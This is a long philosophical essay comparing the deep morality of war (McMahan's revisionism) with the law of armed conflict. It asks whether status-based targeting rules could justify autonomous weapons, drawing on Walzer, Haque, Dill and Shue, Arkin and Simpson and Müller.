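# Deep morality and the laws of war as standards for autonomous weapons

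## Two standards for killing in war: moral liability and legal status

Killing in war falls under two standards. One is the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, which consists of the treaties and customs that govern fighting and is the same for both sides. The other is what philosophers call the deep morality of war, the moral principles that determine whom a soldier may kill, whatever the law permits. The revisionists, philosophers led by Jeff McMahan, hold that killing in war is governed by the same moral principles as killing in self-defence outside war. If they are right, the law permits a good deal of wrongful killing. McMahan still thinks that, for now, soldiers on both sides should follow the law. Armed forces now also have weapons that select and strike targets without a person choosing each one, and whether the advice to follow the law covers those weapons is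 a separate question.

Suppose a conscript is asleep in a supply depot thirty kilometres behind the front. His government drafted him, he never wanted to fight, and he has not fired at anyone, but he is in uniform. An enemy scout who has slipped through the lines is aiming at him.

Under the law, the scout may shoot the sleeping man because he belongs to the enemy's forces. According to a note in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), combatants may be attacked regardless of their "military duties, or proximity to combat as such", including those who do logistics, communications or office work. Attacking a person for belonging to the enemy's forces, whatever he has done as an individual, is called status-based targeting. The law does protect a soldier who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or unconsciousness, but ordinary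 sleep does not count.

On the revisionist view, the scout would first need to know whose cause is just. *The Ethics of Killing in War* (McMahan, 2004) calls soldiers who fight in a just war "just combatants" and soldiers whose side has no just cause "unjust combatants". If the conscript's country is resisting an invasion, he is a just combatant who has done nothing to lose his right to life, and shooting him wrongs him gravely, even though the scout has committed no crime. If his country is the invader, whether the scout may shoot him depends on how far the conscript is responsible for what his army is doing and whether killing him would help stop it.

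### Walzer's equality and McMahan's reply

The political theorist Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives a famous moral defence of applying the same law to soldiers whether or not their cause is just. Walzer argues that everyone starts with a right not to be attacked. Since a legitimate act of war cannot violate its victim's rights, the victim must have lost that right through something he did. Walzer thinks soldiers lose it by fighting. In *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (2017), the philosopher Seth Lazar finds two arguments for this view in Walzer's book. One is that a man who threatens others cuts himself off from the humanity he shares with them. The other is that by serving in the armed forces he has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man".

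From this Walzer derives the moral equality of combatants, the principle that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other if they keep the rules. A soldier is responsible for how he fights but not for whether the war is just, which is "the king's business", a phrase that the philosophers Christian Barry and Lars Christie quote from Walzer in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*. Barry and Christie describe the arrangement as a trade in which the soldier gives up his immunity and gains a licence to kill enemy soldiers. His enemy remains free to resist, and neither wrongs the other by shooting.

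The argument from threat does not fit the sleeping conscript well, since he threatens no one at the moment. The argument that he let himself become dangerous fits better, though a man who had to choose between the army and prison may feel that he did not allow very much. Walzer helps with this case in later work, where he argues that military service is collective in a way that binds soldiers together, so that membership alone exposes a man to attack, whatever he does as an individual.

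McMahan replies that people do not lose their rights merely by posing a threat. Suppose a murderer is killing innocent people and a police officer can stop him only by shooting him. She threatens his life but keeps her right to her own, and if he shoots her first, he commits another wrongful killing. Lazar gives the wartime examples of the Allied soldiers who landed in Normandy and the Kurdish Peshmerga who fought to save Yazidis from genocide by Daesh. They threatened the lives of the men opposing them, but it is hard to see how they could have lost their rights against those men by doing so.

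So posing a threat is not sufficient for liability. Revisionists add that it is not necessary either, because a president who orders a drone strike is responsible for a threat that someone else carries out. On McMahan's account, a person becomes liable by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, and so loses the right not to be harmed for a given purpose. McMahan grounds this in justice in *Laws of War*, arguing that if someone must suffer harm, it should fall on whoever is responsible for making that so, not on the innocent. He also separates liability from desert. If a person deserves harm, others have a reason to harm him whatever the consequences, whereas a person is liable only if harming him serves some further end, such as preventing an unjust killing. A man asleep in a depot is therefore not liable to be killed if his death would change nothing.

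Lazar thinks the simplest objection to moral equality concerns civilians. Both Walzer and the law allow soldiers to kill civilians as a side effect only when the deaths are proportionate to the military gain. Lazar argues that an aggressor's gain cannot justify such deaths, and that Daesh's capture of Mosul, for example, could not have justified killing any innocent people. Nearly every war kills some civilians, so soldiers on an unjust side can hardly ever fight permissibly, however carefully they aim. Lazar accepts this objection despite wanting to rescue much of Walzer's position, and I know of no easy way around it.

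Revisionists disagree about whether a conscript who serves the aggressor is liable to be killed. Barry and Christie report that McMahan exempts only people with no responsibility at all, such as someone whom others fire out of a cannon or who could not possibly have known that he posed a threat. A reluctant conscript does not come close to meeting that condition. Barry and Christie themselves hold that soldiers who are not culpable are not liable even when their cause is unjust, and duress and honest error excuse many conscripts. Saba Bazargan raises the further difficulty that many soldiers in an unjust army contribute nothing to its threats. He argues that they are liable as accomplices because they knowingly take part in a shared project.

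The criterion, responsibility for an unjust threat, also applies to some civilians. McMahan accepts that just combatants may in certain circumstances target civilians who bear a significant degree of this responsibility. Deep morality therefore rules out killing many people whom the law allows combatants to target, but it also permits killing a few whom the law protects.

### Where legal status comes from

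The main legal text is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 43 makes every member of a party's armed forces a combatant, apart from medical personnel and chaplains, and gives combatants the right to take a direct part in hostilities. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

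Together, these articles imply that a soldier may kill an enemy soldier, though none states it outright. Civilians have a general protection from attack, combatants do not share it, and combatants have a right to fight. A person can thus become a lawful target by membership, as the conscript did on the day he joined, or by conduct, as a villager does when he picks up a rifle and fires on a patrol. The villager remains a lawful target only while he is participating in the fighting. How much counts as participation is uncertain because neither the Geneva Conventions nor their Protocols define it, as the ICRC (2006) pointed out in a background paper.

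A person's legal status does not depend on the cause for which they fight. The Protocol's preamble rules out distinctions based on the origin of the conflict or the causes of the parties, so an invader has the same status as the man defending his village against him.

Article 43 doesn't mention uniforms either. Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack, in order to protect civilians. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, an armed combatant keeps his status if he carries his weapons openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for it. The article does not change the usual practice of regular units wearing uniforms. The rule was a political compromise. The ICRC's casebook on the law of war describes powerful states that wanted clearly identified combatants and weaker ones that wanted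 to go on fighting under occupation, where permanent identification is practically impossible.

A uniform is a visible sign of legal status but does not create it, and the two often do not match. A chaplain may wear a uniform without being a combatant, a wounded soldier is still in uniform after the law has begun to protect him, and a soldier on leave in civilian clothes remains a member of the armed forces. Because soldiers cannot check an enemy's enlistment from a distance, they rely on a working rule, the uniform rule, under which they may attack a person in enemy uniform unless a protection such as surrender applies.

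Some philosophers have argued that putting on a uniform amounts to consenting to be attacked. Soldiers on both sides would then have waived their rights against attack, which would restore Walzer's moral equality between them. McMahan's counterexample in *Laws of War* is a young Pole who hears that the Nazis have invaded and rushes to enlist. It would be absurd to think that he gives the Nazis permission to kill him. He wears the uniform to uphold the convention that soldiers attack only other soldiers, because that convention draws fire towards him and away from civilians. McMahan compares him to a parent who distracts a predator from her child. The comparison seems right, and it explains how a uniform can mark someone as a lawful target without changing his moral rights.

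A rule that identifies targets by their uniforms tracks legal status fairly well in wars between regular armies, but it tracks moral liability poorly. This is because eager volunteers and reluctant draftees wear the same uniform, and because one army may consist almost entirely of people who are not liable at all.

### Putting a machine in the scout's place

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention" after a person has switched it on. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. The user decides to launch the weapon but does not choose the particular person or object that triggers a strike, or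 the exact time and place of the strike, and will probably not know these beforehand.

The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, so it includes landmines. It excludes missiles that steer themselves to a target picked by their operator, and software that only recommends targets to a human commander. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. Mines are a long-standing exception. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people before armies develop them, and it warns that the range of targets is already widening.

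Cases like the conscript's are still mostly hypothetical for autonomous weapons. In such a case, the enemy would send not a scout but a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target. Its target profile would be built around the conscript's uniform, and it would find him asleep outside the depot. His legal status and moral liability would be the same as before, but no human being would have looked at him and decided to kill him.

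The revisionists' advice to soldiers may not apply to autonomous weapons. McMahan believes that just combatants keep their moral right not to be attacked, but that the law should, at least for now, permit unjust combatants to kill them, largely because soldiers are so badly placed to judge whose cause is just. He thus concedes that status-based law should govern soldiers even though it permits some wrongful killing. But he had human soldiers in mind, and a machine does not hold beliefs about the justice of its war in the way a soldier does.

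A more practical question is whether a machine can follow the rules at all. Recognising a uniform may be the easy part. The weapon would also have to spare chaplains, the wounded and anyone trying to surrender, and the ICRC doubts that a target profile can do this. This question is separate from whether the reasons for letting soldiers rely on the uniform rule extend to machines. A machine might apply that rule perfectly even though the reasons for it apply only to human beings, or the reasons might extend to machines before any machine is good enough to follow the rules.

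## Why revisionists tell soldiers to follow the law

McMahan's argument for keeping the present law begins with the revisionist claim that war has no special morality. If it did, he argues in *Laws of War*, someone might have to establish whether a state of war existed before knowing whether a killing was murder, and he finds that hard to believe about basic morality. Yet the law of armed conflict gives the invader and the defender the same permissions, and McMahan has to explain why he wants to keep it that way.

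McMahan's explanation is mostly about what soldiers know. Most of them believe that their war is just, and he thinks soldiers in unjust wars are almost as likely to believe it as anyone else. In another essay, *War* (2012), he writes that soldiers have few facts, few chances to deliberate and hardly any education in the ethics of war. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria told soldiers to refuse a patently unjust war but thought that in cases of doubt "they had better fight", and most later writers have agreed with him. McMahan expects most soldiers who suspect that their cause is unjust to insist that it is just and fight anyway, because admitting the doubt would force them to decide whether to refuse.

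If the law permitted only soldiers with a just cause to kill, it would restrain almost no one on the unjust side. Every government at war declares its cause just, and no court corrects it with any authority during the fighting, so soldiers on both sides would think the permission applied to them. Yet the law has to let the just side kill enemy soldiers, because nobody can fight a just war otherwise. In a passage of *Killing in War* (2009) that the philosopher Michael Otsuka quotes in *Licensed to Kill* (2011), McMahan concludes that the law must for now permit both sides to kill, since forbidding the unjust side to do so would be "wholly inefficacious".

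Otsuka reports McMahan's reasons for not punishing soldiers after a war for having fought on the wrong side. Punishment could do harm. The winner would do the judging, and an invader who won would put the defenders on trial. If the just side was winning, enemy soldiers who expected prison would have less reason to surrender. There would also be far too many defendants to give each a proper hearing.

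None of this explains why the law should protect all civilians. Lawmakers could treat both sides alike by letting every soldier do whatever a just combatant may morally do, including killing the occasional civilian who bears heavy responsibility for an unjust war. McMahan doubts that universal civilian immunity has any foundation in basic morality. He traces it to each state's interest in preserving its own society, to the fact that killing civilians usually serves no military purpose, and to a professional code that confines soldiers to fighting one another. But he thinks even a narrow legal exception would be disastrous. The unjust side would claim it, probably more often than the just side, and the just side would be tempted to use it more often than it should. He thinks it is better to deny the just side a few morally permissible attacks.

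Unlike the others, that last argument depends on how soldiers with a just cause would behave, as well as on how their enemies would. It would therefore still hold to some extent even if everyone knew which side was in the right.

### Ignorance of the cause and ignorance of the individual

The scout aiming at the sleeping conscript may not know whether his own side has a just cause, and he doesn't know how far the conscript is responsible for anything. Discussions of the law of war often treat these two kinds of ignorance as one. McMahan gives much more weight to ignorance about whether the cause is just, which he calls the most important of soldiers' epistemic disabilities.

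Ignorance of the individual is certainly severe. In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* (2011), McMahan lists what a person's liability depends on, including:

- how much wrongful harm will probably occur unless someone harms him, and how far harming him would reduce it
- how much he contributes to that harm
- whether he contributes intentionally, recklessly or negligently
- how far excuses reduce his responsibility
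- whether other people are more responsible than he is

No one can work this out by looking through a rifle scope. To judge the conscript, the scout would need to know what the depot supplies, what the conscript believed when he was drafted, and what would have happened to him if he had refused to serve.

McMahan accepts this ignorance because he thinks most soldiers on an unjust side are liable anyway. They go armed into a war zone, prepared to kill, and so raise the risk to innocent people even if they never fire. Many soldiers in support roles also make a necessary contribution. Most of an aircraft carrier's crew do no fighting, for example, but the planes could not fly without them. On this account, a soldier who knew his cause was just would usually be shooting at people who were liable, even if he knew nothing else about them. If he knew his cause was unjust, he would hardly need to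 learn anything about the enemy soldiers, because almost none of them would be liable to be killed by him.

If the scout instead had a complete file on the conscript but didn't know which side was in the right, he still couldn't tell whether the man was helping to threaten anyone unjustly. Better information about individuals would therefore not remove McMahan's main reason for a neutral law. This matters for any machine that might be better than a soldier at reading people.

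This ranking depends on McMahan being right that most unjust combatants are liable, a claim Lazar has attacked with what he calls the responsibility dilemma. If a small degree of responsibility is enough to make someone liable, many civilians on the unjust side are liable too, and the theory permits something close to total war against them. If liability takes a large degree of responsibility, many soldiers are not liable, and even a just war becomes nearly impossible to fight. McMahan replies that a typical civilian's vote or taxes make a negligible difference to the war, while a typical soldier substantially increases the risk that innocent people will die. This reply works fairly well for riflemen and aircraft crews, but less well for a sleeping storeman who has never wanted to fight. If armies contain many like him, not knowing whether a particular enemy is liable becomes a serious problem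 even for soldiers who are sure their cause is just.

### A gap that holds "at present"

McMahan attaches the phrase "at present" to nearly every statement of the concession. He thinks the laws of war should ideally aim at justice, so that harm falls on the liable and not on the innocent. He rejects the common view that they should aim only to make wars rarer and less destructive. The law of self-defence does not count an injury to a mugger as equal to an injury to his victim, and ideally the laws of war would make the same distinction.

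Bringing the laws of war closer to deep morality would take several changes. Philosophers would need a better theory of what makes a cause just, and armies would have to train soldiers in moral judgment as well as combat. The law on starting wars would have to become more detailed. The UN Charter allows force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack, which McMahan considers crude. Above all, he wants a neutral international court to apply the improved law, preferably before a war begins or while it is in progress. A soldier could then rely on the court's ruling instead of trusting his government, and states could begin to rewrite the rules of fighting to favour the just side.

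In *Limiting the Killing in War* (2012), Janina Dill and Henry Shue doubt that a court would be enough. They point out that the International Court of Justice would probably take several years to rule, and that even if a court ruled quickly, soldiers would still be influenced by their own state's schools, newspapers and officers. Some would remain unsure about their cause, and others would go on believing in it. Still others would accept the ruling but fight anyway, because their government could punish them much sooner than the court could.

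Soldiers of this last kind are a problem for McMahan's proposal, since a court ruling can tell soldiers that their war is unjust but can't remove their fear of refusing to fight. McMahan already recognizes that some soldiers suspect the truth and fight anyway when he explains why the unjust side would use any permission given to the just side. To influence these soldiers, the court would need some power to protect those who refused to serve. Still, Dill and Shue describe this obstacle as contingent, a product of the current international order, so they leave McMahan's "at present" standing on this point, although the obstacle may last a very long time.

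### What the concession leaves standing

A killing can be wrong even if the law should permit it. Lazar illustrates this in a survey article, *Just War Theory*, with a society so violent that the only way to limit deaths is to legalise every assault short of murder. Any attempt to forbid assault there would weaken the law and raise the murder rate. A citizen could sensibly support the law, but that would not make it morally permissible for him to hit someone. According to Lazar, most revisionists see the laws of war in the same way. They want to keep the laws but reject the attempt to show that the laws are morally correct.

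Telling a soldier to follow the law is therefore more limited advice than it sounds. The law forbids him to shoot prisoners or attack civilians, but it does not require the scout to shoot the sleeping man. Deep morality still applies to whatever the law leaves open. It may require a just combatant to hold his fire, and it requires an unjust combatant to stop fighting altogether. If he won't stop, he should at least follow the law.

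McMahan sees a puzzle in his position. If we suppose, for the sake of argument, that an unjust combatant who kills a just one commits murder, then McMahan is recommending a law that permits a form of murder to prevent bad consequences. Yet he is not a consequentialist, and he does not think that one may commit a murder to stop other people from committing more of them. He answers that permitting a form of murder by law is very different from committing one. Lawmakers who permit these killings create conditions in which people will predictably violate fewer rights. He adds that there is doubtless more to say.

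A young woman defending her country might complain that the lawmakers gave up her legal protection to benefit others. McMahan could reply that a prohibition would not have protected her, because the invader's soldiers would have ignored it. But if it would have led even a modest number of them to stay at home, the lawmakers did give up some of her protection, and they could not fully answer her complaint by distinguishing between permitting murder and committing it.

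McMahan compares the unjust combatant to a murderer who shoots the police officer trying to stop him. Otsuka objects that the murderer breaks a just law, whereas the soldier acts under a permission that McMahan himself calls morally justified. Otsuka concludes that the soldier has a moral right to kill, at least in the sense that others have a duty not to punish him for it. He imagines that the victors of the Second World War could have punished ordinary German soldiers accurately, in proportion to their guilt, and without prolonging any war. He thinks most people would still find this wrong. He argues that the soldiers' excuses can't explain why, because no one lets off a terrorist or a war criminal who has equally good excuses.

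McMahan agrees that nobody should punish such soldiers, since it is wrong to punish people who have broken no law. But the law exempts them only because it is so hard to tell just combatants from unjust ones, and a killing permitted for that reason can still be wrong. McMahan's position seems stronger, partly because of something Otsuka concedes. A court may convict an innocent man after a fair trial. The state had a justified licence to imprison him but still wronged him, which is why it releases him and sometimes pays compensation when the truth comes out. In the same way, a killing may wrong a just combatant even if others have no right to punish the killer.

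The philosopher Linda Eggert offers a more general defence. Critics call revisionists irrelevant, because their theory changes nothing in the law, and incoherent, because they want killings they consider gravely wrong to stay legal. Eggert compares the gap between deep morality and the law to a distinction in debates about social justice between fundamental principles and rules of regulation, which a society adopts to get things done in light of the facts. A tax office may sort houses into a few price bands even though some neighbours with nearly identical houses will then pay different amounts. Someone can support the bands as a practical measure while thinking that difference unfair. On this view, the laws of war are rules of regulation, and deep morality supplies the principles for judging them.

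The tax analogy answers the charge of incoherence, since a tax office doesn't contradict itself by enforcing an unfair bill. But the gap between law and morality is much larger in war. An unfair tax bill is a small wrong, and a justified system can contain many of them, whereas the laws of war tolerate the killing of people who have done nothing to lose their right to life. The defence therefore also needs McMahan's factual claim that any stricter rule would have worse results. Eggert is sceptical of the usual obstacles to bringing law closer to morality in military operations with humanitarian aims. *Law and Morality in Humanitarian Intervention* (2022) argues that the obstacle there is the indeterminacy of international law about the use of force.

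### Haque on the law's authority

McMahan's reasons support enacting certain laws, but they do not obviously give a soldier reason to obey them. A law might reduce suffering overall because it influences most people, while a particular soldier might still do better by following his own judgment. The legal philosopher Adil Haque thinks a soldier's obedience needs further justification, and he tries to provide it in *Law and Morality at War* (2017). Among his critics, Jonathan Parry and Daniel Viehoff give the fullest account of his argument, in *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*.

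Haque borrows a theory of authority from the philosopher Joseph Raz. On Raz's theory, someone has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following his directives than by deciding for yourself. A patient who takes the dose her doctor prescribes, despite a hunch that half would do, is acting sensibly even if the doctor is occasionally wrong, because she can't reliably tell when. Haque argues that soldiers are poor judges of who is liable, because fear and hatred distort their judgment and they tend to overestimate both their own reliability and the guilt of the other side. A soldier who follows the law will therefore commit fewer wrongs than one who judges case by case.

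This is harder to extend to soldiers who fight for an unjust cause, since Haque agrees with McMahan that they have no legitimate targets. He argues that the law serves them too, because they still do wrong when they obey it, but less than they otherwise would. Killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, even when the soldiers are equally innocent, because civilians are more vulnerable and less able to defend themselves, and because soldiers often accept danger to draw fire away from civilians.

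Haque thus starts from soldiers' ignorance about the individual target, whereas McMahan starts mainly from their ignorance about whether their cause is just. The two would therefore advise the scout differently. In an article also called *Law and Morality at War*, Haque (2014) argues that mere membership of an army, even one with an unjust cause, does not make a person morally liable to be killed, and he calls this the main gap between law and morality. His book accordingly advises just combatants to ignore the law's tolerance of a killing when the target obviously has a non-combat role. If the scout can see that the conscript is a storeman, Haque would advise leaving him alone, because on his account the law has no authority in such cases, even though status-based targeting makes the storeman a lawful target.

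Parry and Viehoff object that Haque compares too few options. He asks whether a soldier does better by following the law or relying on his own judgment, but another rule might serve the soldier better than either. They imagine an ambulance driver who gets overexcited at speed and endangers pedestrians. He would drive more safely if he obeyed the radio controller, who sends him down quiet streets, and more safely still if he played soothing music through headphones, although he could not then hear the controller. Surely he is not bound to obey the controller when he could use the headphones instead.

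A just combatant might likewise refrain from attacking civilians except where their responsibility is relatively clear. An unjust combatant might do less wrong by killing a few civilians than by killing a very large number of innocent soldiers, but the law never allows that choice. Parry and Viehoff think that if the rules are meant to correct soldiers' errors, a single set is unlikely to be best for both sides. They also note that Haque's argument doesn't require the rule to be law. A soldier could get the same benefit by adopting a private rule against attacking civilians.

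How damaging this is depends on whether soldiers could really use the alternative rules. Parry and Viehoff accept that a rival rule must work for people with the same fears and biases. Under an exception for "clear" cases, a frightened and angry soldier would have to decide which cases are clear, so McMahan's prediction of abuse applies directly. The objection that one rule is unlikely to suit both sides is harder to answer. McMahan can explain that both sides must have the same rules because each will claim whatever the other is allowed. Haque cannot use that explanation without giving up the idea that the law has authority over each soldier because it serves him.

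Even if Haque's argument succeeds, it does not make the killings right. Parry and Viehoff describe a lifeguard who skipped the training session where she would have learned where a sandbank was. Three people are drowning, and she could save them all if she had the knowledge she should have. Without it, the best she can do is follow the directions of an old man on the beach and save two. She ought to follow them, but she still wrongs the swimmer who dies. A soldier who obeys the law because he would do worse by his own judgment is in a similar position towards the innocent people he lawfully kills.

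Haque also disputes that the law permits these killings in any strong sense. In Just Security's *A Right to Fight?*, he argues that the laws of war constrain soldiers without authorising them to do anything. On this reading, the combatant's right to take part in hostilities is only immunity from punishment by the enemy state, and both sides are equal in what they may not do. That would make the gap between law and morality much smaller. The political theorist Christopher Finlay replies in *Justification and Legitimacy at War* (2019) that Haque leaves out the soldier's own state. International law does not stop states from placing their soldiers under a legal duty to fight, and a duty to fight implies permission. The conscript's enemy therefore has a real legal licence, and Finlay thinks he needs moral guidance from outside the law to decide whether to use it.

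### Dill and Shue on necessity

McMahan and Haque both want the law to bring soldiers closer to respecting individual rights. Dill and Shue think this is the wrong aim for rules of combat. They make the same criticism of Walzer, because he too tries to justify killing soldiers by showing that they have lost a right.

Dill and Shue argue in part that war is a fight between collectives, and that most of the harm an individual suffers comes to him as a member of one, not because of his own choices. Even a perfect system for detecting liability could not match injuries to responsibility, because a person either passes the threshold of liability or does not, while injuries range from a scratch to paralysis. They ask what fault in deciding to enlist could make it fitting to come home quadriplegic. They also suggest, more speculatively, that war produces more harm than the wrongs of all the individual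 soldiers could account for, so some harm would be left over even if everyone received exactly his due. The point about thresholds and injuries does not depend on this hypothesis.

Dill and Shue argue that the rules of war can instead limit the killing. Armies committed to winning would ignore rules that made winning impossible, so the rules should permit one way of winning and prohibit the others. They find this principle in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which a military commission drafted at the Russian government's request and which banned explosive projectiles weighing under 400 grams. According to its preamble, the only legitimate object in war is "to weaken the military forces of the enemy". Dill and Shue call this the St Petersburg assumption and take it to mean that an army must weaken those forces directly.

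Military necessity, the requirement that force be needed to weaken the enemy's forces, can be a dangerous idea without this assumption. If "necessary" meant necessary for whatever a government wanted from the war, it could cover bombing cities to break civilian morale. With the assumption, necessity covers only action against the enemy's armed forces, and that action must still respect the law's other prohibitions, such as the one on excessive harm to civilians. Soldiers become targets because their state has chosen them to do the fighting, regardless of their guilt or consent.

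Dill and Shue argue that rules can protect civilians' rights but not soldiers' rights, so the rules should protect civilians' rights. They acknowledge that this gives little comfort to a dead soldier's family. They deny that they are weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives for the greatest net benefit, a calculation they say they cannot make sense of. They also reject the old military argument that attacking whoever would end the war soonest is kinder in the long run, because such a rule would not restrain anybody.

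Dill and Shue argue against McMahan that rules based on liability are either unworkable or hypocritical, because they are presented as respecting individual rights but permit killing people who are not liable. This is partly unfair, since McMahan says openly that the present law permits wrongful killing. The two sides disagree about whether anything could close the gap between what the law permits and what individual rights require. McMahan expects better institutions to narrow it, while Dill and Shue think no institution could make combat respect each soldier's rights, whatever a court might rule about which side is just.

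Their own proposal has difficulty with the sleeping conscript. They warn that killing more soldiers does not always bring more military success, citing the trenches of the First World War and the American body counts in Vietnam. Which killings are necessary, they write, is an empirical question that calls for practical judgment. But they also praise their framework for sparing soldiers such judgments by giving them a clear and simple rule, to engage only combatants. The rule is no longer so simple if the scout must ask whether this man's death is needed, but if he need not ask, the necessity requirement does not protect the conscript. The most natural solution is to have commanders judge necessity when they decide whether to attack the depot, and to let the scout rely on the uniform once they have decided.

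### Waldron's caution

In *Deep Morality and the Laws of War*, Jeremy Waldron (2018) worries that philosophical criticism could weaken the laws of war, which are not robust. A critic who shows that civilian immunity has weak foundations may make soldiers less likely to respect it without putting anything in its place. Waldron notes that McMahan does not treat his moral critique as a programme for legal reform, and more generally urges the utmost caution.

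He also thinks that philosophers underestimate how difficult the conditions are in which soldiers must apply the rules. Rules that soldiers can follow amid fear, confusion and violence need technical provisions that look arbitrary to philosophers. Such provisions can be conventional and still matter a great deal. It is a convention that red rather than blue means stop, but a driver who ignores a red light may kill someone. Finlay cites an earlier essay in which Waldron calls civilian immunity a "deadly serious convention", one that soldiers may not rightfully breach however much responsibility particular civilians bear for the war. McMahan's Polish volunteer sees his uniform in much the same way.

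Finlay resists the conclusion. He thinks an authoritative political leadership could sometimes design a special rule for a particular conflict, identifying certain groups of responsible civilians as targets, and that soldiers might then do better by following it than by respecting the immunity of all civilians. Political leaders, rather than individual soldiers, would decide on the exception, but this raises McMahan's worry about abuse again, because every government at war claims its cause is just.

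Keeping the rules intact also has dangers. In *War*, McMahan argues that neutral rules of combat, to the extent that they make war less terrible, may also make political leaders more willing to start one. He thinks the rules of the nineteenth century, when there were almost no legal limits on going to war, arguably helped to bring about the First World War. That claim would be very hard to test, whereas soldiers clearly do harm when they make their own exceptions to civilian immunity.

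## The view that a machine that follows the law as well as a soldier may be used

If a soldier may rely on an enemy's uniform without asking whether the man wearing it is liable, it seems that a machine could rely on it too. Most people who defend autonomous weapons in this way start from the law and not from revisionism, but anyone who accepts McMahan's concession can reach their conclusion in a few steps:

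1. Soldiers may attack people because of their status, without finding out whether they are liable.
2. To apply the status rules, a soldier needs only facts that he can recognise from outside, such as a uniform, raised hands or a disabling wound.
3. A machine can recognise these facts at least as well as a soldier can.
4. Such a machine does nothing that the law forbids a soldier to do, and makes no more mistakes than he would.
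5. Using the machine is therefore no worse than sending the soldier.

The concession supplies only premise 1. Premise 2 is a claim about the content of the law, and premise 3 is an engineering claim that only tests can settle. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that it makes no moral difference whether a person or a machine singles out the victim.

Critics often attack premise 2 by arguing that a weapon would have to read people's intentions. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that the law does not require this when the enemy wears a uniform, because identifying clothing is object recognition. The philosopher Nathan Wood extends the point to surrender in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026). Additional Protocol I protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention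 to surrender", so the soldier must make his intention clear, for example by dropping his weapon and raising his hands. Where fighters wear no uniform, Wood suggests that a cautious machine should hold its fire until someone uses a weapon against people it is meant to protect. The machine would then miss some people who can be lawful targets, such as a lookout or a man directing mortar fire by telephone, but these mistakes would spare people rather than kill them.

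### Arkin's standard

The roboticist Ronald Arkin set the standard that most of this debate uses. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he asks whether robots could follow the existing laws of war as well as soldiers do, or better. Just Security summarizes the starting rules in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. A robot may fire only if its rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when to shoot, oblige it to and doing so breaks no law of war. He adds in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that engineers need not reproduce all of a human's moral faculties to meet this standard.

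Arkin's main reason for optimism is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway holding something long may die if he waits to find out what it is, so he is tempted to shoot. An army can let a robot wait and risk losing it. Arkin also notes that people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, which he thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks the standard set by ordinary soldiers is lower than people like to imagine. In a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General, about a tenth of the soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property.

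He does not expect robots to reach the standard soon or easily, and he thinks they will reach it first in narrow situations in wars between states, not in counterinsurgency. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. But he argues that if robots did better than soldiers, fewer civilians would die and armies might have a moral duty to use them.

That argument works only if robots do better than soldiers. The philosopher Erich Riesen thinks it is enough for them to do equally well. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), he starts from Bradley Strawser's principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, and extends it to trauma and guilt. A machine that follows the law as reliably as a remotely piloted drone spares the pilot these burdens, and most of the blame for mistakes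 moves to commanders, manufacturers and governments. But Strawser's principle covers only just actions, so Riesen argues for developing such weapons for use in just wars. If an invader's soldiers are wronging the people they kill, sparing those soldiers danger and distress is little reason to use machines instead.

### Risk to civilians

Arkin's case depends on counting lives, a method many just war theorists reject because it allows an army to sacrifice some people to save more. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons without relying on totals. They are responding to Robert Sparrow, who imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Sparrow argues that nobody could be put on trial for the attack, because the designers built the machine to learn, the commander could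 not predict what it would do, and a robot cannot be punished. He concludes that armies may not use a weapon if nobody can be held responsible for its killings.

Simpson and Müller reply that people who launch nearly autonomous robots remain responsible, just as people who arm children do, even though the children partly make their own choices. For less autonomous machines, they borrow an idea from engineering. A bridge must be reliable to a certain degree, which they call its tolerance level. If it collapses under conditions it should have withstood, the engineer, the inspector or the driver of an overweight lorry is to blame. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, possibly nobody is, because the resources needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere. Public authorities would likewise set how reliably a weapon must avoid civilians, engineers would build it to that level,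 and commanders would use it only in the conditions it was designed for. Some wrongful deaths might still be nobody's fault.

A bridge, however, benefits the people who take the risk of crossing it. An army that replaces soldiers with robots seems to make its own people safer by putting enemy civilians in danger. Simpson and Müller reply that those civilians would otherwise be attacked by human soldiers. They imagine a population of 20 million, each with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that about 40 people can be expected to die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11, but only by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. They agree that this policy is objectionable although it saves many lives. Another removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths. The benefits are unequal, but nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller think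 robots could distribute risk in this way, with the army's own soldiers out of danger and enemy civilians somewhat safer than they would be in an attack by human soldiers.

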